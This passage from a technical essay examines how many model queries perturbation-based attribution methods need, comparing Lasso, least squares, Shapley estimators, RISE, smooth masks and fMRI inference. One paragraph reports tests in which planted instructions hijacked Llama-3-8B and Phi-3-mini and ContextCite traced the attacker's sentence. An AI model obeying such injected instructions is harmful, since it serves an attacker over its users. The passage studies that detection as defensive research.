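The band exists, but twelve features are too few to show how much it matters. For d = 12 and k = 2, Wainwright's formula gives 12 measurements for Lasso, and least squares also needs 12 for a unique solution, so in theory Lasso has no clear advantage at this size. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, the formula gives 75 measurements, while least squares needs 1,000. An analyst can also narrow the band with moderate computation by running Lasso first and then searching exhaustively among, for example, its 20 largest coefficients, which takes only 15,504 fits. This works if Lasso ranks all five relevant features in the top 20, which is much easier than ranking them in the top five.

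A second experiment by Karakaya and Ercetin keeps T below d and varies the noise. The relevant coefficients are all +1 or −1, and the decoders are ridge and Lasso, each again keeping the k largest coefficients. When the noise is strong, both almost always select the wrong set. As it weakens, both error rates fall quickly to near zero, and Lasso's falls first. This supports using a sparse decoder. However, ridge, a dense decoder, also recovers the exact support with fewer than d queries, which is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion that the number of queries needed grows with d when the decoder ignores sparsity.

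Karakaya and Ercetin then removed the noise and added a fixed quadratic term α·zᵀQz, which makes pairs of features interact. Both decoders now kept making errors even when the linear part was stronger than the quadratic part. They attribute this error floor to a shortage of information in the answers. But the quadratic term is a fixed function of the mask, so a decoder given α and Q could subtract it. The experiment therefore establishes a limit only on linear decoders that don't know α and Q.

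### A penalty is a bet about the explanation

A penalty has the same effect as a prior, a probability distribution over explanations before any query. If the coefficients are independent draws from a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|Φᵢ|/b), the most probable explanation given the answers is the Lasso solution with λ = σ²/(Tb). A Gaussian prior with variance τ² gives the ridge solution with λ = σ²/(Tτ²). Exhaustive search corresponds to a prior in which every set of k features is equally likely and all other sets have zero probability.

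Lasso's output is sparser than its prior, a Laplace distribution, whose random draws are almost never exactly zero. Lasso gives some features a weight of exactly zero because it reports the single most probable explanation, so a zero weight does not mean the answers have shown that feature to be irrelevant.

Assuming that the explanation is sparse saves queries because it rules out all the others. The answers to 75 queries can identify a sparse list of 1,000 coefficients, but not an arbitrary one. The assumption can mislead when the true explanation is not sparse. Suppose five segments each add 0.2 to the output and 900 others each add 0.01, so that the complete photograph scores 10. Lasso with a moderate λ keeps the five and drops the 900, which supply nine tenths of the score, and its output looks the same as it would if the 900 did nothing.

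The usual check, predicting the answers to fresh random masks, may not expose this. If each mask keeps half the segments, the many small contributions largely average out, and the five large ones account for 69 per cent of the variation. The surrogate fits the random masks reasonably well, but it predicts 5.5 for the complete photograph instead of 10. An analyst should therefore also compare the surrogate's prediction for the original input with the model's output, which takes one query. KernelSHAP forces these two values to agree, because its scores have the completeness property.

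### Features that look alike to Lasso

If two features are on and off in exactly the same masks, we cannot separate their effects using the model's answers. Suppose their joint coefficient is 1. Lasso can divide this between them in any proportion, including giving it all to one feature, because the fit and the sum of absolute values stay the same, so the result depends on the software. Ridge always gives each feature 1/2, because equal shares minimise the sum of squares. Neither result is evidence about which feature the model used.

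This problem arises when there are few masks. With 20 random masks that each turn on half of the 1,000 segments, there is a 38 per cent chance that at least two segments have identical on-off records. Two segments that look alike in the photograph do not cause the problem, since the regression uses only the masks, which the analyst draws independently.

Features with nearly identical mask columns also cause errors. Suppose one feature matters, another doesn't, and their columns have a correlation of 0.99. Without noise, Lasso still selects the right one. With noise and λ set to 3σ/√T, it also selects the irrelevant feature about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent if the columns were uncorrelated. If both features matter but have opposite effects, +1 and −1, their contributions nearly cancel in almost every mask, so any λ above 0.01 sets both coefficients to zero.

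The general requirement is the irrepresentability condition, one of a family that Wainwright calls mutual incoherence. For every irrelevant feature j,

| zⱼᵀZ_S (Z_SᵀZ_S)⁻¹ sign(Φ_S) | ≤ 1.

Here zⱼ is the irrelevant feature's column of mask values, and Z_S holds the columns of the relevant features. Least squares predicts the irrelevant column from the relevant ones, and the resulting coefficients are added up after reversing the sign of any that belong to a feature with a negative effect. If the total is larger than 1 in absolute value, Lasso cannot return the exact support, even without noise.

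For example, let two uncorrelated features each have an effect of 1, and let an irrelevant third have a correlation of 0.6 with both. These correlations total 1.2, so the condition fails. Lasso can lower its penalty by replacing a little of each of the first two features with the third, which gets a coefficient of about 0.7λ. More queries with the same correlations won't remove this coefficient, although lowering λ makes it smaller.

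Independent half-full masks satisfy the condition, with a total near zero, as long as the regression includes an offset. Without the offset, all the columns resemble one another, and the total rises to 0.83 with five positive effects. Most masks drawn with KernelSHAP's weights keep nearly all the segments or almost none, so at 1,000 segments any two columns have a correlation of 0.73, and the total is 0.93 even with an offset. Chance correlations in a finite sample could then easily break the condition, so Lasso on KernelSHAP's masks should need many more queries than the threshold for independent measurements suggests.

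### Is LIME Lasso, and is KernelSHAP least squares?

Karakaya and Ercetin present their Lasso decoder as a stand-in for LIME and their least-squares decoder as a stand-in for KernelSHAP. The Lasso decoder is a reasonable stand-in for LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues described it, although the experiment doesn't weight the masks or include the final refit.

The second label is less fair, because KernelSHAP's regression is meant to estimate every Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee did not offer it as a way to identify the k features that matter. In an exactly linear model the Shapley values equal the coefficients, so the two tasks have the same target, but in other models the targets may differ.

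The public packages don't always use the methods that both labels suggest. By default, the lime package selects features without Lasso. It adds them one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise takes those with the largest weights in a ridge regression. It then fits a ridge regression to the selected features. The shap package's kernel explainer has long applied a Lasso-type selection step by default when there are many features. Defaults change between versions, but someone who runs both packages on 1,000 segments may well get a dense method from lime and a sparse one from shap. The experiments cover Lasso and least squares, and a user has to check the settings to know which of them applies.

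### The cost of Shapley values

Shapley values are a dense target. An estimator has to return d numbers, and a guarantee that covers every possible model cannot assume that most of them are zero. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove one of the strongest current guarantees of this kind. Their method samples masks, with sizes drawn from a particular distribution, and averages the outputs with suitable weights. With

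T = (4dDC²/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

queries, the Euclidean distance between the estimated and the true list of values is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. C is the largest absolute output, and D is a number that stays below π² for the Shapley value however large d becomes.

Earlier proofs bounded the error of each feature separately and then combined the d bounds, which put an extra ln d in the formula. Li and colleagues remove the ln d by bounding the error of the whole list of features at once. Another bound, for a modified KernelSHAP, had no ln d but grew in proportion to 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ), so it became much larger when high confidence (small δ) was required.

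This guarantee can allow errors larger than the Shapley values themselves. If the output is a classifier's probability, subtracting 1/2 leaves the Shapley values unchanged and makes C equal to 1/2. For d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula then requires 3.4 million queries. An overall error of 0.1 allows a root-mean-square error of 0.003 per feature. The 1,000 values add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.001, about a third of the permitted error.

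How the requirement grows with d also depends on which error the analyst holds fixed. It grows linearly for a fixed overall error. For a fixed root-mean-square error per feature, d cancels out and the requirement hardly changes with resolution. If that error has to shrink in proportion to 1/d, as the average score does, the requirement grows like d².

If five features have Shapley values of 0.2 and the rest have zero, an overall error of 0.14 is small enough to guarantee the right top five. The formula gives 1.7 million queries for that error, compared with Lasso's threshold of 75 for five features. Most of the difference arises because the Shapley bound holds for every function with bounded outputs, whereas the Lasso threshold assumes the function is exactly linear and sparse.

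The error is usually smaller for real models than in the worst case. The expected squared error of the estimator is at most dD/T times the mean square of the outputs on the sampled masks. If the outputs typically stay within 0.1 of the constant that the analyst subtracts, about 9,300 queries bring the root-mean-square overall error down to 0.1. Adalina, the adaptive version of the method, learns a function whose Shapley values are all zero as it runs and subtracts it from the outputs, which reduces their mean square without changing their Shapley values. Li and colleagues also explain that querying each mask together with its complement, as KernelSHAP software commonly does, reduces the error if the outputs for the two masks have a positive average product.

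Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, improves KernelSHAP's regression by sampling masks according to how much each one influences the fit. It needs on the order of d log d queries. Its guaranteed error bound grows with the part of the model's behaviour that the best linear fit leaves unexplained, so the guarantee is strong for a nearly linear model but may be too loose to be useful when interactions dominate.

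### Lasso on a language model's context

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the sparse approach to trace a language model's statement to the documents in its prompt. It treats each sentence of the supplied text as a feature. It deletes a random subset of the sentences, half of them on average, and computes the probability p that the model would still produce its original statement. It then converts p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which suits a linear fit better because it has no upper or lower limit. After repeating this 32 to 256 times, it runs Lasso with λ = 0.01 and uses the coefficients as the attribution.

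In one example with 98 sentences and 32 queries, two sentences are mainly responsible for the model's statement. Wainwright's formula suggests that 32 queries are enough to recover about three relevant sentences out of 98, so this example is just within the limit. Articles in TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, average 166 sentences. At that length, 32 queries would be enough to recover only two relevant sentences, and 256 queries would be enough for 23.

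Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the sparsity assumption by deleting sentences one at a time. Few deletions changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more, even in long texts. Lasso also predicted the effects of new deletions more accurately than least squares when queries were few. However, the sparsity check misses two sentences that state the same fact, as any one-at-a-time test of an OR model does, because either sentence is enough to support the statement.

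With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity on three datasets and two models. The tests measured how far the statement's probability fell when the highest-scoring sentences were removed, and how well the scores ranked the effects of random deletions. A method can do well on both without identifying the exact support. Tests with planted instructions come closer to having a known answer. ContextCite gave the attacker's sentence the top score in 90 of the 91 cases where that sentence had hijacked Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini the rate was 90 per cent for handwritten attacks and 85 per cent for automatically optimised ones, in sets of about twenty examples each.

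Later work has mostly tried to avoid running new queries for each attribution. According to *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces statements through long agent conversations, ContextCite needs 64 runs of the model per attribution, compared with one for scores based on attention. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use random deletions on a set of training examples to learn how much weight to give each of the model's attention heads. Attributing a new statement then requires no deletions, and they report accuracy comparable to that of methods that run new queries each time.

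Another approach estimates the effect of deleting each sentence alone. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds this up with shortcuts such as a smaller substitute model, and describes ContextCite's regression as an approximation to the same quantity. However, the regression coefficients can differ substantially from the effects of single deletions. For example, if two sentences state the same fact, Lasso can give both a positive coefficient, even though deleting either one alone has almost no effect.

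Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that surrogate methods have no formal accuracy guarantee for modern models. They estimate the effect of deleting each of the d tokens on its own, to within an error proportional to ε. The number of model evaluations this takes grows like √(ln(1/ε))/ε and does not depend on d. The method needs derivatives of the model, and the guarantee holds only if the effects of deleting many tokens together shrink quickly enough as the number of deleted tokens grows.

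## Resolution, segments and spatial structure

A finer segmentation gives the decoder more possible supports to tell apart, but it doesn't give the analyst more queries. At some resolution the answers can no longer carry enough information to name the support. Karakaya and Ercetin call this the critical resolution and define it as

d_crit = max{ d : log₂ C(d, k) ≤ T·C }.

The left side of the inequality is the support entropy, and C on the right is the capacity in bits per query. The paper concludes from the strong converse that exact recovery is impossible at any finer resolution.

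With a fixed number of queries, recovery need not fail suddenly as resolution increases. Suppose ten features matter and 25 queries supply 3.3 bits each, or 83 bits in total. The critical resolution is then about 1,450 segments, but even at 50,176 pixels, Fano's inequality only shows that the error probability is at least 37 per cent.

### Which supports are possible

The definition keeps k fixed as d grows. With k = 10, doubling the budget from 25 to 50 queries raises the critical resolution from 1,450 to about 460,000 segments, far more than the number of pixels in the photograph. If instead a fifth of the segments matter at every resolution, the same doubling raises it only from about 120 to 235. The benefit of extra queries therefore depends heavily on whether k stays fixed or grows with d, which the analyst usually can't check.

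Three calculations for the 224 by 224 photograph show how much the assumption matters. If any five pixels could be the support, the entropy is

log₂ C(50176, 5) ≈ 5 log₂ 50176 − log₂ 5! ≈ 71 bits.

If any tenth of the pixels could be the support, it is

50,176 × (0.1 log₂ 10 + 0.9 log₂(10/9)) ≈ 23,500 bits.

If the support is a single upright rectangle, two of the 225 vertical grid lines and two of the 225 horizontal ones determine it. There are 25,200², or about 635 million, such rectangles, so the entropy is 29 bits.

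At 3.3 bits per query, the three cases require at least 22, 7,100 and 9 queries respectively. A rectangle of 71 by 71 pixels covers a tenth of the photograph, so the second and third cases can describe regions of the same size and differ only in which other regions were possible. Doubling the number of pixels in each direction adds 10 bits to the first case and 4 bits to the third, but quadruples the number of bits in the second.

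Real objects take more bits to describe than a rectangle but fewer than an arbitrary set of pixels. Consider a connected region without holes whose outline is 300 pixel edges long. We can describe it with a starting point, which takes 16 bits, and a list of whether the outline goes left, right or straight on at each step, which takes at most log₂ 3 bits per step. The whole description therefore needs at most about 490 bits. For an object of a given shape, the length of the outline grows with the square root of d, so the entropy grows much more slowly than the number of pixels.

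The critical resolution therefore depends on the prior over supports as well as on the photograph and the query budget. Regularisation can change it, since a penalty acts as a prior. An analyst with the right prior can work at a much finer resolution from the same query answers. But a decoder that considers only single rectangles will return one rectangle even if the model used two separate eyes.

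### The Astronaut experiments

Karakaya and Ercetin tested their account in 2026 on "Astronaut", a portrait that comes with the image-processing package scikit-image. They marked the face with a rectangle and built an artificial model that sums the pixel intensities inside the rectangle and adds Gaussian noise. Because they used this model instead of a neural network, they knew the right answer exactly.

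For each resolution, they divided the picture into d superpixels with SLIC, a standard segmentation algorithm, and queried the model on random masks. They then fitted a regression and measured the correlation between its coefficients and a reference map, which assigns each superpixel the fraction of its area inside the rectangle.

In an illustration with 800 queries, the map built from about 60 superpixels lines up with the face, while the map built from about 10,000 pixels doesn't locate it. A second experiment fixes the query budget T at 300 and gradually increases d. The correlation stays high while d is well below 150, then drops quickly and heads towards zero as d approaches and passes 300. Karakaya and Ercetin mark a "soft" limit near d = T/2 and a "hard" limit near d = T, and they say no decoder can avoid the collapse.

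However, the support entropy has no special connection with the points T/2 and T. With k = 10, it rises only from 50 to 60 bits between d = 150 and d = 300. An information shortage would cause the collapse there only if the 300 answers together supplied roughly 50 to 60 bits, which would be a coincidence. By contrast, in a regression without a sparsity penalty, d = T is where the unknowns begin to outnumber the equations.

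A simple calculation shows that the regression alone could produce such a curve. Karakaya and Ercetin do not give the noise level or the size of the face, so the calculation assumes that the face fills 5 per cent of the picture and contributes 1 in total, spread evenly, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. With 300 half-full masks, the correlation between the least-squares coefficients and the true values is more than 0.99 at 60 segments, about 0.96 at 150, 0.77 at 250 and 0.4 at 290.

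At 290 segments, about 15 overlap the face. Identifying them takes 82 bits, and the answers could provide up to about 440. Wainwright's formula also gives a Lasso threshold of about 185 measurements, well below 300. So in this example, least squares fails on answers from which Lasso should recover the support. Ridge with a very small penalty would fail in much the same way, while a larger penalty would reduce the drop.

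It therefore matters which decoder they ran. Their procedure specifies ridge regression, but the caption of the same figure and a later section refer to Lasso. If they used ridge, the experiment probably shows the limits of ridge. A collapse at the same place with a well-tuned Lasso would be better evidence of an information limit, although a decoder that uses the shape of the face might still succeed.

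### A face has more segments at higher resolution

A fixed k doesn't suit this experiment, because a face that fills 5 per cent of the picture covers about 3 of 60 segments, 15 of 300 and 500 of 10,000. If any set of 500 pixels could be the support, the entropy at 10,000 pixels is about 2,860 bits, compared with 37 bits for k = 3.

Each answer also becomes less informative as the face is cut into more pieces. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the information from T queries as roughly constant in d, which is reasonable if k and the sizes of the coefficients don't change, but here each piece contributes less as the number of pieces grows. A random mask keeps about half the pieces, and the kept share stays closer to one half when there are more of them, so the answers vary less. In the example with noise of 0.05, one answer supplies up to 2.5 bits when the face has 3 segments and about 0.13 bits when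 it has 500 pixels.

With 800 queries at pixel level, the total is about 105 bits, far too few to identify 500 arbitrary pixels. But the correct region in this experiment is a rectangle, and a prior restricted to rectangles reduces the information needed to about 25 bits, because a 100 by 100 grid contains only about 25 million of them. An exhaustive search could count how many of each rectangle's pixels each mask kept, and correlate these counts with the answers. The correlation would be about 0.4 for the true rectangle, while chance correlations would rarely exceed 0.2. Neighbouring rectangles would score nearly as well, so the search might misplace an edge by a pixel or two, but it would find the face.

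The scoring also favours coarse maps, because the reference map is as coarse as the explanation. For example, a photograph might be divided into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide, and contain an object of 64 by 64 pixels that is offset from the grid by half a cell in both directions. An explanation that gives every cell its exact share of the object has a perfect correlation with the coarse reference, but a correlation of only 0.72 with the pixel map. With cells 8 pixels wide and the object again offset by half a cell, the correlation with the pixel map would be 0.93. Choosing a resolution means weighing this loss of detail against the errors from estimating more coefficients.

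### Superpixels and low-resolution masks

Superpixels are the simplest way to build in spatial structure. The analyst assumes the pixels in a segment belong together and estimates one score for each segment. This leaves fewer unknowns, and removing a whole segment usually changes the output more than removing a single pixel.

Using fewer features also limits how unstable the scores can be. Lin and colleagues' bounds imply that if a small change to the model alters every masked output by at most 0.01, the list of Shapley values can change by up to 0.02√d, where d is the number of features. This worst-case change is 0.14 with 50 segments and 4.5 at pixel level.

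A badly placed boundary does most harm when a segment contains regions with different effects on the output. If half a segment is dog and half is grass, the grass gets the same score as the dog. If one half raises the output by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.3, the segment gets a score of zero and both effects disappear from the explanation. More queries won't help in either case, since every mask switches the two halves on or off together. Superpixel algorithms are designed to follow visible edges, but those edges may not match the boundaries of the regions the model uses as evidence.

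Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid fixed segments. They give two reasons for not masking pixels independently. Scattered changes to pixels can cause large, unrepresentative swings in the output, and a larger space of masks takes more samples to cover. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, each with probability one half.
2. Enlarge it to slightly more than the size of the image, blending smoothly between cells.
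3. Crop it at a random offset of up to one cell in each direction.
4. Multiply the image by this mask and record the model's output.
5. After thousands of masks, score each pixel by the average output, weighted by how visible the pixel was.

Covert and colleagues point out that, apart from the blending, a pixel's RISE score is the mean output when that pixel is visible. This mean is meaningful for any model, linear or not, but averaging uses queries inefficiently. Suppose the output is a sum of contributions from 49 cells, five of which add 0.2 each. Least squares could recover all the contributions exactly from 50 suitable queries. With RISE's averages, a relevant cell scores 0.1 higher than an irrelevant one, and the scores still have random errors of about 0.01 after 4,000 queries.

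Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Practice hasn't changed much since. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also reports that thousands are typical, and suggests coarser versions for the very large images of whole microscope slides.

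The random offsets prevent any single grid line from spoiling the map, but they also blur it. If a model depends on only one pixel, RISE with 32-pixel cells produces a bump about 46 pixels wide at half its height, so two small features 20 pixels apart merge into one bump. Petsiuk and colleagues also report noisy maps, especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes.

"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" attributes LIME's weaker maps to its reliance on superpixels. In one of the paper's tests, which restores the highest-scoring pixels to a blurred image and tracks the class probability, RISE scored 0.727 and LIME 0.694 on the same network. But RISE used 8,000 queries and LIME used 1,000, so the test doesn't separate the effect of superpixels from that of the number of queries.

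Another option is to draw masks at full resolution and blur them. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) describes this as softly grouping neighbouring pixels, which makes a mask more likely to remove a complete local pattern. It recommends blurring only for high-dimensional inputs, because the blur trades some correctness for usefulness.

### Searching for one smooth mask

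Instead of averaging over many masks, an analyst can look for one mask that has a large effect. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), Fong and Vedaldi search for a small region whose deletion lowers the output. Let rᵢ, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which pixel i is deleted, so that the mask is 1 − r. As Sarpong and Commey present it, the method minimises

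f(x(1 − r)) + λ Σ rᵢ + μ TV(r).

The second term keeps the deleted area small. The third, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels of r. If every rᵢ is 0 or 1, this is the length of the region's outline. A 71 by 71 square has a total variation of 284, while the same number of scattered pixels has about 20,000. Without a penalty like this, the search usually finds patterns that exploit quirks of the network, as adversarial examples do.

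Total variation doesn't require the analyst to place boundaries in advance, but it is biased against thin shapes. A line one pixel wide and 200 pixels long has an outline 402 pixels long, about 2 per pixel of area, compared with 0.06 for the square. If a model recognises a crack in a weld or a few letters on a sign, the explanation may therefore omit them or surround them with irrelevant background.

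The three terms also measure different things, and Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that there is no clear way to compare the masks produced by different values of λ and μ. They instead fix the mask's area at a share a of the image and look for the smooth mask of that area that gives the highest output when the rest of the image is blurred.

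To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values and penalises any difference from a list with the target share of ones and the rest zeros. To enforce smoothness, it starts from a smaller grid and spreads each value over its neighbourhood with a fixed kernel, so that the mask cannot change faster than the kernel does. The search is repeated for areas from 5 to 80 per cent, and the result is the smallest area at which the output reaches its value for the complete image. Each search takes 1,600 gradient steps, which require access to the model's derivatives.

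A mask's area is easier to interpret than a penalty weight. For 98.45 per cent of the ImageNet validation images, the output also rose consistently with the area, up to the reported size. But fixed areas cause their own boundary errors. If the relevant object fills 7 per cent of the photograph, a 5 per cent mask cuts off part of it, and a 10 per cent mask must include about 1,500 pixels outside it.

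Fong and colleagues say that no smaller mask would produce an equally high output. That holds only among masks that are smooth enough, and only if the search has found the best one, which a gradient search on a neural network can't guarantee. Matching the original output also doesn't mean that the mask contains everything the model used. In one of their examples, a region covering about 15 per cent of the image scored higher than the complete image.

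### Coarse-to-fine search in text

Text is often already organized in a hierarchy of chapters, sections and sentences. Suppose a book has 16 chapters of 16 sections with 16 sentences each, and a language model's answer depends on one of the 4,096 sentences. Deleting the chapters one at a time, then the sections of the chapter that mattered, then the sentences of the section that mattered takes 48 queries, compared with 4,096 for testing every sentence on its own. If three sentences in different chapters matter, the search takes 112 queries.

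The search saves queries by examining the contents of a chapter only if deleting the whole chapter changes the output, so it can miss sentences that matter. If one sentence in a chapter raises the output and another lowers it by the same amount, deleting the chapter changes nothing and the search misses both. The same happens if two chapters contain the same fact, because deleting either one leaves the fact in the other. Splitting an argument across two chapters does less harm if the model needs both halves, since deleting either chapter then changes the output and the search only takes more queries.

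Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that their account of resolution may extend to tokenisation, the step that splits text into the units a language model reads. They argue that splitting text very finely could push TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for these tokens, into an impossible region like the one they report for images. They report no experiment on this and leave it to future work.

Finer tokens may not make the relevant features harder to recover. An explainer can score words or sentences whatever tokens the model uses, as ContextCite does with sentences. Smaller tokens also need not add uncertainty about the support. Choosing ten relevant words out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, and it still takes 78 bits if the tokeniser splits every word into letters, provided the decoder treats the letters of a word as relevant or irrelevant together. Finer tokens would make TokenSHAP less accurate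 mainly because it estimates a separate value for each token.

### Brain imaging and spatial tolerance

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem before anyone applied attribution to deep networks. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygenation in small cubes of the brain called voxels, and researchers try to identify which voxels carry information about what a person was seeing or doing. According to *Dependent relevance determination for smooth and structured sparse regression* (2017), a full brain volume typically has about 50,000 voxels, while most experiments yield only a few hundred observations. Relevant voxels tend to cluster because the voxel grid divides continuous brain structures at arbitrary places.

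The samples here are data points rather than model queries. A researcher can't control each voxel in a volunteer's brain independently, so neighbouring voxels are correlated in the data. With masks, the analyst can make the columns of the design matrix independent. The regression also describes how brain activity relates to a task across many scans, rather than explaining a single output of a trained model.

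Chevalier, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Spatially relaxed inference on high-dimensional linear models*, seek a guarantee that allows errors in location of up to a distance δ. Statisticians often control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false discovery. Chevalier and colleagues count a discovery as false only if it is more than δ from every voxel that matters.

Their procedure groups neighbouring voxels into clusters no wider than δ, averages the data within each cluster, and tests every cluster with a version of Lasso that yields p-values. It multiplies each p-value by the number of clusters to correct for multiple testing, and assigns the result to every voxel in the cluster. It then repeats these steps with other clusterings, made from random subsets of the data, and combines the results.

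The guarantee holds because no cluster is wider than δ. If a voxel is more than δ away from every relevant voxel, its cluster can't contain a relevant voxel, so a valid test will rarely select that cluster.

The theorem assumes that voxels within δ of each other are not negatively correlated and that their effects do not have opposite signs, since opposite effects could cancel within a cluster. It also assumes that the clusters are uncorrelated with one another. Chevalier and colleagues admit that this is often untrue in practice and offer a correction. With the Lasso-based test, the error rate is guaranteed only as the number of samples grows.

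They tested the method on simulated 40 by 40 images, which have 1,600 features, of which four 4 by 4 squares were relevant. In the run they illustrate, the Lasso-based test without clustering found only three features when they limited the family-wise error rate to 10 per cent. With 200 clusters and repeated clustering, the method recovered the four regions almost perfectly. Over 100 runs, it also kept the relaxed error rate within its target.

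The tolerance in that setting was δ = 6, which is wider than the squares. If distance means horizontal plus vertical steps, up to 156 irrelevant features around each 16-feature square could be selected without counting as false discoveries. The resulting map was much tighter than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the method will find every relevant region. Using 400 clusters reduces δ to 4, while using 100 raises it to 8 and generally makes the regions easier to detect.

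The approach should transfer fairly well to masked queries. An analyst who switches grid cells on and off independently meets the assumption about uncorrelated clusters by design, and can shift the grid at random between runs, as RISE does. The analyst still needs the assumption about signs, and must also assume that the model responds linearly to the mask. If both assumptions hold approximately, the analyst could report, with an error rate, that the model relied on something within 16 pixels of a marked spot.

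## Features that act only together

Suppose a model outputs 1 if all m relevant features are present and 0 otherwise. With m = 20, a random mask that keeps each feature with probability one half makes the model output 1 with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. An analyst who tries 1,000 such masks on a photograph divided into 1,000 segments will almost certainly get 1,000 zeros. Removing each segment on its own from the complete photograph also takes 1,000 queries, but it finds all 20 relevant segments, because the output drops to 0 exactly when the missing segment is relevant.

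As with the OR model, the number of queries needed depends on the masks. Masks that keep half the segments would need at least 6.7 million queries to identify the 20 relevant ones, while masks that keep each segment with probability 0.966 make both outputs about equally likely. The task is then group testing, because the output is 0 if the mask removes at least one relevant segment. An analyst can also choose each mask after seeing the previous output, removing half of the remaining candidates at a time, and find all 20 in at most 200 queries.

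Masks that keep nearly all the features work for this model but not for others. Suppose a model has two separate sets of ten relevant features, and either complete set is enough for an output of 1. Removing one feature from the complete input doesn't change the output, and neither does adding one feature to an empty input. An analyst can still find both sets by choosing each mask based on earlier outputs. The analyst removes each feature in turn and puts it back only if the output drops to 0. After 1,000 queries, only one of the two sets is left. To find the other, the analyst restores everything except one member of that set and repeats the procedure.

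### When the form of the model is unknown

Both searches rely on knowing roughly how the features combine. If the output can depend on k features in any way, it might be 1 for only one of their 2ᵏ on-off patterns and 0 for all the others. Each mask tests one pattern. If every pattern is equally likely to be the one that gives 1, an analyst who makes fewer than 2ᵏ⁻¹ queries will see only zeros more than half the time. For k = 20, a 50% chance of finding the pattern takes about half a million queries, even if the analyst already knows which 20 features to test.

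A simple adaptive search comes fairly close to this limit:

1. Draw two random half-full masks that agree on all the relevant features found so far, and query both.
2. If the answers are the same, draw another pair.
3. If they differ, query a mask halfway between the two, keep whichever half of the path still has different answers at its ends, and repeat until the two masks differ in one feature. That feature is relevant.

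As long as any relevant feature is missing, a pair gives different answers with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. The whole search therefore takes at most about k·2ᵏ⁺¹ + k log₂ d queries on average. For d = 1,000, this is 370 queries at k = 5 and 42 million at k = 20. Fixing all the masks in advance usually takes more queries. For k = 5 and an on-off output, about 1,800 half-full masks are enough to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of success, by a union bound over all competing functions.

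The work required grows exponentially with the number of relevant features, k, but only logarithmically with the resolution. Dividing the photograph more finely therefore adds little work if k stays the same. But if the finer division splits each relevant segment into four, and the decision requires every piece, k rises from 5 to 20.

### Why more queries do not help a linear decoder

The simplest interactions are between pairs of features. Karakaya and Ercetin added these in their curvature experiment through the term α·zᵀQz, which left both ridge and Lasso with an error floor. They scaled the matrix Q so that at α = 1 the quadratic term was, on average, as strong as the linear part. Lasso kept its advantage over ridge only while α was small.

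Part of the floor comes from what a linear decoder estimates. Over half-full masks, the best linear fit to the product zᵢzⱼ is zᵢ/2 + zⱼ/2 − 1/4, so each interaction leaks into the coefficients of both its features. With unlimited queries, the coefficient of feature i tends to

Φᵢ + α Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ

instead of Φᵢ. An irrelevant feature whose interactions add up to 1.2 will therefore rank above a relevant one with a coefficient of 1 and no interactions, however many queries the analyst makes.

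A decoder that includes products of features does not have this problem. With d = 100, there are 4,950 pairs of features. Estimating every single and paired effect takes about 5,050 queries if Q is unrestricted, but if only ten pairs interact, a sparse regression over all of them should need only a few hundred. Karakaya and Ercetin did not test such a decoder.

The experiment's definition of success also makes the floor hard to interpret. It counts only the features in Φ as relevant, although the output also depends on every feature with a non-zero entry in Q. For a feature that is either on or off, zᵢ² = zᵢ, so any diagonal entry of Q acts as a linear coefficient. No number of queries can separate these entries from the true linear coefficients unless the decoder knows αQ or the diagonal of Q is zero. A decoder could reproduce the model perfectly and still get the wrong support.

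### What one score per feature can express

A decoder can also fail because the explanation has no room for the right answer. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, ask how well any list of d scores can predict the effect of adding or removing features. With v(S) again the output when the mask keeps only S, they define the insertion error of a set S as

| v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ |,

where the sum is over the features in S. The deletion error compares the same sum with the drop in output when S is removed from the complete input. They then add up the errors over all 2ᵈ sets.

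For the model that needs all d of its features, scores of zero have a total insertion error of only 1, because they are wrong only for the complete set. The deletion error is much larger, since removing any non-empty set of features lowers the output by 1. To get a large insertion error, You et al. use a slightly more complicated model. They divide the features into three equal sets, A, B and C. The model adds 1 to its output if all the features in A and B are present, and another 1 if all the features in B and C are present.

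Their theorems state that the smallest possible total error is the solution of a linear program, and that any feasible point of the dual program gives a lower bound on it. They do not state how fast the bound grows. For that, You and colleagues solved the program numerically for d from 2 to 20 and fitted exponential curves, which they label as conjectures. The fitted totals are

insertion: 4.778 + exp(1.332 + 0.198d)

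deletion: −1.030 + exp(−1.171 + 0.665d).

The insertion total therefore grows about 1.22-fold with each added feature, and the deletion total about 1.94-fold.

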